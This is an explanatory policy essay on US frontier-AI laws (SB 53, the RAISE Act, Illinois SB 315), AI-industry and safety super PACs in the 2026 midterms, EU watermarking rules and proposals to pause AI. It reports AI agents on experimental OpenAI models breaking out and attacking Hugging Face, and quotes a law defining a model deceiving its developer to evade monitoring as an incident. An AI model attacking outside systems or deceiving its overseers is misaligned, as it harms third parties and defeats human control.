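Opponents meanwhile turned to *pre-emption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In mid-2025 the Senate considered a moratorium on state AI regulation, but it collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise less than a day after agreeing to it (Transformer, *Who really won the moratorium fight?*). In August investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, funds that may spend unlimited sums on American elections. It had around $100 million and wanted a single national rulebook in place of state laws. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), such funds aim to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

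After SB 53 passed, a software industry association cited it as a reason for Congress to adopt one national framework (Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*). In December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Transformer also reported that New York's governor was trying to make the state's RAISE Act more like SB 53.

SB 1047 clearly provoked the lobbying of 2024, and there is fair evidence that state safety laws attracted some of the later political spending. By mid-October 2026 Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million to oppose Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. But the moratorium came before SB 53, and states were regulating many other uses of AI. The cryptocurrency industry had also already built a similar fund without a safety movement to provoke it. AI companies would probably have organised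 eventually, though perhaps with less money and different targets.

### What the midterms can show

Bores lost his Democratic primary in June 2026, even though Public First, a pro-safety network that gets much of its money from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to help him. His defeat was Leading the Future's biggest success, but the group didn't gain much from it because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

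By October the industry fund had reported no new donations for the quarter, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a $25 million donation after his own staff protested. Hashim and Irwin think the fund's founders underestimated how much money AI safety supporters would raise to oppose them. If so, the industry's campaign provoked opposition just as SB 1047 had.

In November the fund lost its most expensive general-election race, for a Senate seat in South Carolina, after spending $4.8 million on it (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that industry groups had done poorly and safety groups had "won big". He expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less and to pass a strong federal law with narrower pre-emption in early 2027.

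The results are weaker evidence than they look, because Democrats won almost everywhere. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the candidates the two networks backed in the general election, but omits most of those Leading the Future backed in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (industry) | 1 won | 3 lost |
| Public First (safety) | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |

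A candidate's party predicts 12 of these 13 results, and knowing which network backed the candidate adds almost nothing. In one Florida district, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the industry's candidate, a Democrat, won. Two newer pro-safety groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked ten candidates. All ten lost, but nine were Republicans. The safety side also spent more, $44.4 million to $27.9 million by Gage's count.

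Win rates are also easy to inflate. The cryptocurrency industry's main fund advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the fund had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Poll results differ on how much voters cared about AI and data centres. In a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue, fewer than 0.5 percent called AI or data centres the most important one (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The wording of the questions probably explains most of the gap, since many people will agree that an issue matters when a pollster mentions it.

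The midterms show that, in a very good year for Democrats, the industry's money could not stop candidates who favoured regulation. They don't show that pro-safety spending elected anyone, or what would happen in a year when Republicans did well. Still, safety advocates have more state laws and better prospects in Congress than they had after the 2024 veto. There is good evidence that campaigning provokes opposition, but not that the opposition has left safety advocates worse off.

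Partisanship is a more serious danger for them. Public First deliberately supported candidates from both parties, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, paid for $2.5 million in advertisements against two Republican senators. If Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, its laws may last only as long as Democrats hold power. That hasn't happened yet. A super PAC that Trump supports attacked Democrats over their own links to data centres, and Florida's Republican attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

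### The dispute over a mass movement

Until recently, most safety advocates worked quietly with companies and officials. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht urged them not to replace this approach with a popular movement. He thought a movement could damage two of their assets, their credibility as experts and the public's unprompted support for regulation.

Leicht argued, in part, that AI safety is poorly suited to a movement. Britain's campaign to leave the EU could unite very different people behind one fixed demand, but useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would by now have an unworkable demand. Road-safety campaigners can change their demands and check the number of deaths to see whether they are on course, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling. He therefore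 expected other causes, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of big companies, to take over the movement.

He also feared losing the support that already existed. The Senate had rejected the moratorium with 99 votes, which he attributed to opposition that senators believed was genuine, much of it from the populist right. Politicians treat 5,000 protesters as evidence of what many more voters think. If a foundation has paid to organise them, that evidence is much weaker, and opponents can use the funding to dismiss everyone else who agrees with the protesters.

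People who want a mass movement reply that the quiet approach has failed. It produced President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded, and parts of the EU's AI Act, which the EU then moved to weaken and delay (Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*). Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organised groups will shape what it passes. In a 2025 survey, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI, so advocates may need allies who care more about jobs or children.

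In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues instead that most people and politicians have never heard of the danger from superhuman AI, so advocates should state it plainly and worry less about looking respectable. Alfour designed a campaign for ControlAI, a British group that lobbies against such AI. The group has the means to reach people, since one video that it paid a popular creator to make had 1.6 million views, although its own YouTube videos had just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). View counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind, though.

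Leicht's warning has a date and specifies several mechanisms, so we can check it against events. He was right that opponents would call the movement fake. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article on the partisan website The Dossier, accused Humans First of being a front for wealthy donors. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in September 2026, David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" it (Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). But there is little sign that these accusations reduced public support. The industry was open to the same charge. Transformer reported that an industry group spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to build a list of "grassroots" supporters.

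The evidence on extreme protest is thin. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, says a radical wing can help moderates by drawing attention to an issue, or discredit them, especially if it turns violent. Her group found that Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads, was unpopular but made home insulation a much bigger issue, and that moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen when the public sees moderates and radicals as separate, but he doubts it would happen in AI safety, where the two may share funders.

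In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht's supporters can cite this as an example of the association he feared. Transformer suggests that organised politics might have given such anger a better outlet, and notes that decades of climate activism led to little violence against oil executives. One attack can't settle the question, and it happened when a protest in the same city could draw a couple of hundred people at most.

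Leicht's prediction of capture is the hardest of his predictions to judge. In November, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and many Democratic advertisements attacked tax breaks for data centres. These are the neighbouring causes he expected to take over. But a campaign advertisement in Montana featured a safety researcher warning of human extinction, and Michigan's Democratic Senate candidate called for a ban on superintelligent AI.

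It is also unclear how much of this any movement caused. Hashim and Irwin link the public's anger to a series of incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' wishes, and those incidents would have made news without any protests. What the new Congress does will be better evidence. If it restricts data centres but doesn't require safety tests for the most powerful models, Leicht will have been largely right about capture.

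## AI laws in force: disclosure, audits, thresholds and watermarks

Three American states have passed laws on *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The laws are too new for there to be much evidence of how companies respond. But the texts are public, so anyone can read them as a compliance red team would, looking for the least a company could do to comply.

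### What the laws require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 after the veto of SB 1047, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The three laws use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that this was deliberate.

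The template covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Most duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

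| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2027 |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that qualifies as a large developer.

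The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments, set out in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which was signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. These laws change little, so they are unlikely to do great harm. They are more likely to simply not work, with companies publishing more documents and otherwise behaving as before.

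### Published safety frameworks

A large developer writes the framework it has to follow. In Illinois, each company also chooses the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous. A company that promises not to release any model that passes a certain test of weapons knowledge breaks the law if it releases one, but hardly anyone could prove that a company had broken a promise to use "appropriate safeguards". The easiest way to avoid a violation is therefore to promise less. A company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

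An accusation made in September 2026 under California's law shows how this incentive works. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including of the danger of losing control of a model, but did not do so for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, lawyers at other companies will probably notice that OpenAI is in trouble because its commitment was specific.

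Some companies also make their promises depend on what competitors do. A "marginal-risk" clause allows a company to consider releasing a riskier model if its rivals have already released unsafe ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU's AI Office told signatories of its code for general-purpose AI that they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable evidence.

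The case for frameworks is that legislators know too little to write detailed rules. Brookings describes SB 53 as a way to build evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. Publication also lets outsiders compare companies and notice when one weakens its promises. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because it had a written commitment to check against. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) judges the law less favourably, as a foundation that covers the tested principles only partially or vaguely.

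The state could require every framework to name the tests the company runs and the results that would stop a release. This small change would remove much of the reward for vagueness, and companies would still choose the thresholds.

### Incident reports

In Illinois, a "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) without permission, and this causes death or injury
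- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An attack in July 2026 shows how much this may leave out. Hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. This is one side's account, from the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The attack apparently injured nobody, and damage of $1 billion seems unlikely. The attack would therefore have to qualify under the fourth definition, and a company could argue that its agents had not deceived it, or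 that the attack didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe.

Another problem is that the deadline gives companies a small reason not to monitor their models too closely. The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company that monitors badly has less to report, though companies have other, stronger reasons to monitor their agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later, but the state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs.

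California sued OpenAI over the attack on 15 November, as the attorney general announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The complaint's title page cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and nuisance. SB 53 could still matter, because a company can violate the unfair-competition law by breaking another law. But the prominence of the older laws gives some support to Dickinson's argument that general rules can handle many of the harms that legislators write new rules to address.

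Even a perfect report might achieve little. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what happens after a company sends a report to California's Office of Emergency Services. Illinois exempts such reports from freedom-of-information requests, and its first anonymised summary of them is not due until January 2029.

Secrecy has a purpose, since a company may describe a failure more honestly to an official than to the press, and a published account could help attackers. Illinois also lets members of the public report incidents, so a victim can alert the state when the developer hasn't noticed an incident or doesn't want to report it. The most useful change would be to add any break-in by a frontier model to the list of reportable incidents, whether or not anyone is hurt.

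### Outside audits

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next time. Few companies are large enough to need these audits, so an auditor with four clients would lose a quarter of this business by upsetting one of them. The auditor could be lenient without lying, because it only has to judge whether the company has "substantially complied".

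A weak framework also weakens the audit. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, but doesn't have to decide whether the company's models are safe. A company with a vague framework should therefore pass easily.

The law does give auditors some power. They can see unredacted documents, though the company may forbid them to take notes or remove copies. They must describe any material departures from the requirements, assess the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor who has read a company's internal documents is much harder to mislead than someone who has read only its website.

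California's legislators removed a similar requirement, due to start in 2030, from SB 53 to reduce opposition to the bill, according to a State Assembly analysis. Illinois kept such a requirement in its own law but allowed time for people to learn the work, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The White House accord allows much less time. Participating companies are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are ready, which favours firms they already know.

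The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, and that only five senators and no House members voted against it. The companies may want one set of rules. Engine, a group that represents start-ups, notes in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed this one as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard for the whole country. The companies are unlikely to have wanted an advantage over smaller rivals, because smaller developers don't have to pay for audits.

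Auditors would have less reason to please the companies they audit if the state assigned them from an approved list or gave each one a fixed term of several years. Illinois has until 2028 to decide whether to do either.

### Revenue and computing thresholds

Hardly any company would keep its revenue below $500 million to avoid the full requirements, because turning away customers would cost far more than writing a framework. Splitting the business in two wouldn't get a company under the threshold, since the Illinois law counts the revenue of affiliated companies together.

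The larger problem is that revenue and computing power are imperfect measures of danger. A start-up with billions from investors and no sales could train one of the world's most powerful models without counting as a "large" developer. In Illinois it would have to report incidents and publish a few basic facts, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses, but it would not need a framework, an audit or a published risk assessment. California's bill first set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million.

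Thresholds based on computing power have a similar weakness. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that they can miss smaller models that reach worrying abilities through more efficient training. One such method is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The Illinois definition counts the computing power used to train a model and to modify it afterwards, but doesn't mention the power used to run another model that produces the training data. A company could therefore copy many of a frontier model's abilities and stay below the threshold.

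These thresholds are still useful because they spare small firms the kind of fixed cost that kept universities out of the market for GM crops, and because a regulator can check who meets them from company accounts and computing records. Testing for danger directly would require agreement on which tests to use. The drafters of SB 53 also knew that the thresholds would become outdated. They acknowledged in the text, summarised in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future.

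California's AI law makes its thresholds hard to change. An earlier version let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but the final version only requires the state's technology department to send the legislature recommendations every year. California therefore has to pass another law to change the thresholds, whereas members of the ozone treaty could tighten a limit at their annual meeting. The same figures now appear in several states' laws, and a draft federal bill closely follows those laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress adopts the template and overrides the state laws, it will also become responsible for keeping the thresholds up to date.

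### Models that companies keep to themselves

The public learns about the risks of a particular model mainly when its developer releases it. Illinois requires a developer to publish a transparency report only when it "deploys" a model, which means making the model available to a third party. If only a company's own staff use a model for a year, the company need not publish a risk assessment of it during that time.

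This probably gives companies little reason to keep models internal, because a transparency report costs very little compared with what a leading model can earn. A heavier duty, such as a year of outside testing before release, would give them more reason, since a company could use the model for its own research in the meantime. Campaigners who ask for tests before release should therefore consider asking for tests before extensive internal use.

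The Hugging Face attack involved experimental models, so a model can harm outsiders before its release. Legislators anticipated some of this danger. In Illinois, frameworks must cover internal use, and the duty to report incidents also applies to unreleased models. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. California has the same rule, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Illinois keeps these summaries confidential, so officials may be the only people outside the company who know about a dangerous internal model.

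Publishing them would let outside researchers check the companies' reasoning. It would also show competitors how far ahead a company was, which could make them rush. A reasonable compromise might be a short public notice that a model has entered extensive internal use, with the technical details kept confidential.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

So far the problems have been loopholes, which make a rule achieve less than its supporters hoped. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a rule can also lower safety when every company fully complies.

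The model has a regulator and two companies. A *developer* makes a general-purpose AI model, and a *specialist* adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They act in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer decides how much to spend on safety.
4. The specialist sees the result and decides how much safety to add.
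5. They sell the product and share the revenue. If either company has pulled out, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. Let *a* be the level of safety when the developer has finished and *b* the level when the specialist has finished. Suppose the product earns *b*, which the companies share equally. The developer's work costs *a*², and the specialist's costs (*b* − *a*)², so each improvement is more expensive than the last. Their profits are

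developer: *b*/2 − *a*²  and  specialist: *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)².

Without a rule, the specialist adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which happens at 0.25. The developer also stops at 0.25, for the same reason. The finished product has a safety level of 0.50, and each company makes a profit of about 0.19.

If the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.40, the product becomes a fifth less safe, even though it was already safer than 0.40. The developer can now do nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The developer's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it no longer has any costs, so its profit rises to 0.20. The specialist's profit falls to 0.04, which is still better than pulling out.

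| Minimum standard | Safety after the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, a standard for the specialist backfires only if it is set between 0.375 and 0.50. A lower standard changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by doing no safety work. A standard of 0.50 or more can't reduce safety below its original level, though the developer still leaves most of the work to the specialist. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful range exists whenever both companies get some of the revenue. The range is wider when the developer gets a larger share.

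Setting standards for both companies can raise both their profits, as the last row of the table shows. They could not achieve this with promises alone. If the developer raised safety to 0.50 without a rule, the specialist would add only its usual 0.25 and make a profit of 0.31, while the developer's profit would fall to about 0.13. The developer expects this, so it does not make the investment. A rule that binds both companies makes each one's promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

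The result depends on several assumptions. The developer must be doing some safety work voluntarily, or it would have nothing to withdraw. Voluntary work is plausible for a fault that customers notice, such as bad medical advice, but less plausible for a danger to people who never buy the product. The specialist must also be able to replace the developer's work. A hospital software company can test medical answers, but it probably can't remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Finally, the regulator must enforce the standard perfectly. The exact shape of the cost curves matters less, because the proof should work for steeper ones too. Laufer and colleagues also found the effect in simulations where the companies invest in both safety and performance.

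The model therefore gives reason to worry about laws that regulate only the businesses that use AI. It doesn't predict that the three state laws will backfire, because those laws apply to AI developers.

The EU's AI Act covers both groups, but on different timetables. Its rules for high-risk uses of AI, most of which were due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. In the model, regulating developers alone still raises safety a little, so the delay should reduce the Act's benefit without making anything worse than before it.

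### The dispute over watermarks

One part of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026 despite the delay, as *Celebrating the AI Act delay* (Fadilpašić, 2026) pointed out to businesses that thought they had more time. Article 50 now requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect, with a transition period for older models. The aim is to help people recognise synthetic content and to reduce disinformation.

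Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the company's method for watermarking text. A language model often has several equally good choices for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one at random. Watermarking instead uses a secret key and the preceding few words to determine the choice. Readers see nothing unusual, but someone with the key can check whether the choices fit the pattern.

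Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts, as a simplified calculation shows. If there were two equally good words at every choice, a human writer would match the watermark's key half the time. The chance of a human matching it 20 times in a row would be about one in a million, so a text that did so would almost certainly be the model's. The chance of matching it three times in a row would be one in eight, which is too high to show that the model wrote the text.

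Critics quickly objected that Anthropic's watermark covers too much. The Act exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, such as grammar correction, but the watermark also marks text that Claude has only proofread, according to *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026). A publisher, however, can run an article written entirely by AI without a visible label if a named person takes responsibility for it. Anthropic replied the next day that light proofreading leaves little or no detectable mark, because nearly all the words are still the author's. But it confirmed that translations carry the watermark, so if a person writes an essay in Hungarian and has Claude translate it into English, the translation looks AI-written to a detector.

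The law also affects people outside Europe. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no reliable way to limit it by region. In October, OpenAI limited its own watermark to the EU, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. The law's global reach therefore depended partly on how one company decided to comply.

Mike Masnick fears that people will use watermarks to accuse careful writers of cheating. In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), he argues that deepfakes, which worried the Act's drafters, have not become the problem people expected. A watermark reduces every use of AI, from checking a draft to writing all of it, to a yes or a no. It shows whether a model chose the words, but readers mostly want to know whether somebody is deceiving them. The biofuel laws caused similar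 trouble by regulating a measurable proxy.

*AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) quotes a different complaint from the writer John Gruber, who thinks it unacceptable for a writing tool to give up any quality for the sake of hidden clues. But Google DeepMind, which developed the technique, found no significant difference in how users rated answers with and without the watermark. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, says quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters therefore set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

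The law's defenders also have a good argument that making watermarks compulsory removes the disadvantage of being the first company to annoy its customers. A standard for both companies does much the same in the model of weak regulation. OpenAI dropped an earlier watermarking plan after almost 30 percent of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use it less if it had a watermark, Search Engine Journal reported. About 190 organisations have signed the code, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

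Both the benefits and the worst of the predicted harms depend on people being able to detect the marks. *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) reports that the public still lacked effective tools for this by early December. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed this kind of watermark in 2022, said he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" about the tools. A mark that readers can't check is little more than formal compliance, though Anthropic has promised to offer a detector. Heavy rewriting will still remove the mark, so a detector could miss a determined cheat and still flag an honest translator.

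The side effect observed so far, the marking of human work that the critics thought the law would leave alone, is therefore modest. Another possible effect could be more serious. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* that researchers had found watermarking may make a model follow its safety rules less predictably. If others confirm this, a transparency rule will have made AI systems less secure.

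### Three questions about the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act takes effect within weeks, so forecasters can still record predictions about it beforehand. Each question below has two versions, and forecasters answer both. Version A assumes the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and stays in force all year. Version B assumes Congress or a court blocks it before 1 April 2027 and no similar federal duties replace it that year. The organiser cancels any version whose assumptions prove false. "The four companies" are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

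1. Will at least two of the four companies remove or weaken a published commitment to delay or withhold a dangerous model between 1 January and 31 December 2027? Three judges with no ties to an AI company compare saved copies of the frameworks from both dates, and the majority decides.
2. Will an AI agent run by one of the four companies break into another organisation's computers during 2027, with the company knowing for more than 72 hours before it tells any public authority? The answer is yes if a company statement, official document or court filing confirms both facts by 30 June 2028, and otherwise no.
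3. Will staff at one of the four companies use a new model in their ordinary work for at least six months of 2027 before the company publishes a risk assessment of it? The same kinds of document settle the answer, with the same deadline.

A higher probability for version A on the first question would suggest forecasters expect the Act to make promises vaguer. On the second, the Act's supporters should hope for a lower probability for version A, since prompt reporting is one of the Act's main purposes. On the third, a higher probability for version A would support the worry that duties tied to release encourage companies to keep models internal.

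The two versions of this conditional forecast could differ for reasons other than the Act, so forecasters should assume the same technical progress and number of break-ins in both.

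## Proposals to pause AI development or restrict model weights

The state laws on frontier developers let companies train any model, however powerful, if they publish how they manage the risks. Pause campaigners want governments to stop such training. Others want to restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Either restriction would go much further than the state laws and, if badly designed, could do much more harm.

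### What pause campaigners ask for

A halt could begin in one country. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI in the United States and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators of the ban could go to prison for 20 years, and the United States would have to seek similar bans abroad. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

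The bill's definition covers any AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that the leading models of 2026 already do, and the new agency would then have to supervise the destruction of products people use every day.

In 2024 the campaign group PauseAI asked for a pause on training any model more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted individual countries to start at once, but didn't expect them to pause for long unless others did too, so it also wanted every UN member to sign a treaty. By 2026 it was asking for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, "ultimately anchored in a binding international treaty" (*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*). The newer wording drops the outdated threshold that Leicht criticised, but doesn't replace it.

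MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, has published a much more detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, and monitor runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than about $500,000 worth of them together outside a monitored site. The coalition would also ban research into more capable general AI. The halt might last for decades, but people could keep using existing models.

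A conditional pause starts only if something specific happens. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which countries would pause once their AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that frontier companies in several countries stop together, subject to verification.

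*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of July 2026, asks for less than any of these because it seeks only the option of slowing down, whether or not anyone uses it. Its signatories, 1,324 employees of AI companies, want the American government to help develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

### Belrose's case against a pause

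The AI researcher Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that campaigners should judge the pause governments would actually adopt, which would probably leave out some countries and cover only software. She expects such a pause to increase the danger from AI in three ways.

If only some countries paused AI development, research would move to the others. Those countries would recruit the researchers who cared least about safety, and could employ them remotely. Illegal laboratories in the countries that paused could rent computers abroad. As the other countries caught up, governments that had paused would come under pressure to end the pause quickly.

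Hardware would also keep improving during a pause. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so after a ten-year pause a dollar would buy 16 times as much. If the pause ended all at once, companies could immediately use all of this accumulated improvement, called a *hardware overhang*. Without a pause, the same improvement would come in small steps, leaving time to study each new model.

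The problem grows if research on training methods continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, each year, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third of what it was. Multiplying the two rates shows how much more a fixed training budget could achieve after a pause that covered only large training runs.

| Length of pause | Gain from hardware | Gain from hardware and algorithms |
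|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 4 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | about 970 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | about 940,000 times |

The last column is close to a worst case, because researchers who can't run large experiments would probably find improvements more slowly.

Belrose's third argument is that safety research needs strong models, because researchers learn whether a method works by trying it on a real system and correcting what goes wrong. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to test, and she thinks most of their theories from that time have aged badly. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have limited them to a model that, in her view, was already fairly well aligned (it tried to do what people wanted).

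She also objects to an effective pause, because enforcing one everywhere would require a global authority so powerful that it might become a permanent tyranny.

### Would research move abroad?

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses historical examples to argue, against Belrose, that regulation can slow a technology without a police state. In the United States, regulation made new nuclear power stations uneconomical from the late 1970s. Research did not flourish elsewhere as a result, and countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970. During the Covid pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines worked less well because the best medical research was still in the West. Most innovation in a field happens in a few cities, and if regulation destroys one of these centres, another country usually can't recreate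 it.

This is good evidence that a pause need not lead to dystopia. It is weaker evidence about AI research, as AI Impacts partly concedes, because AI is easier to develop remotely, easier to copy and potentially far more profitable. AI Impacts also distinguishes between preventing an invention, which it considers fairly easy, and stopping other countries from copying one that exists. By 2026 China had companies close behind the American leaders, so an American halt would face the harder problem of stopping other countries.

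Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

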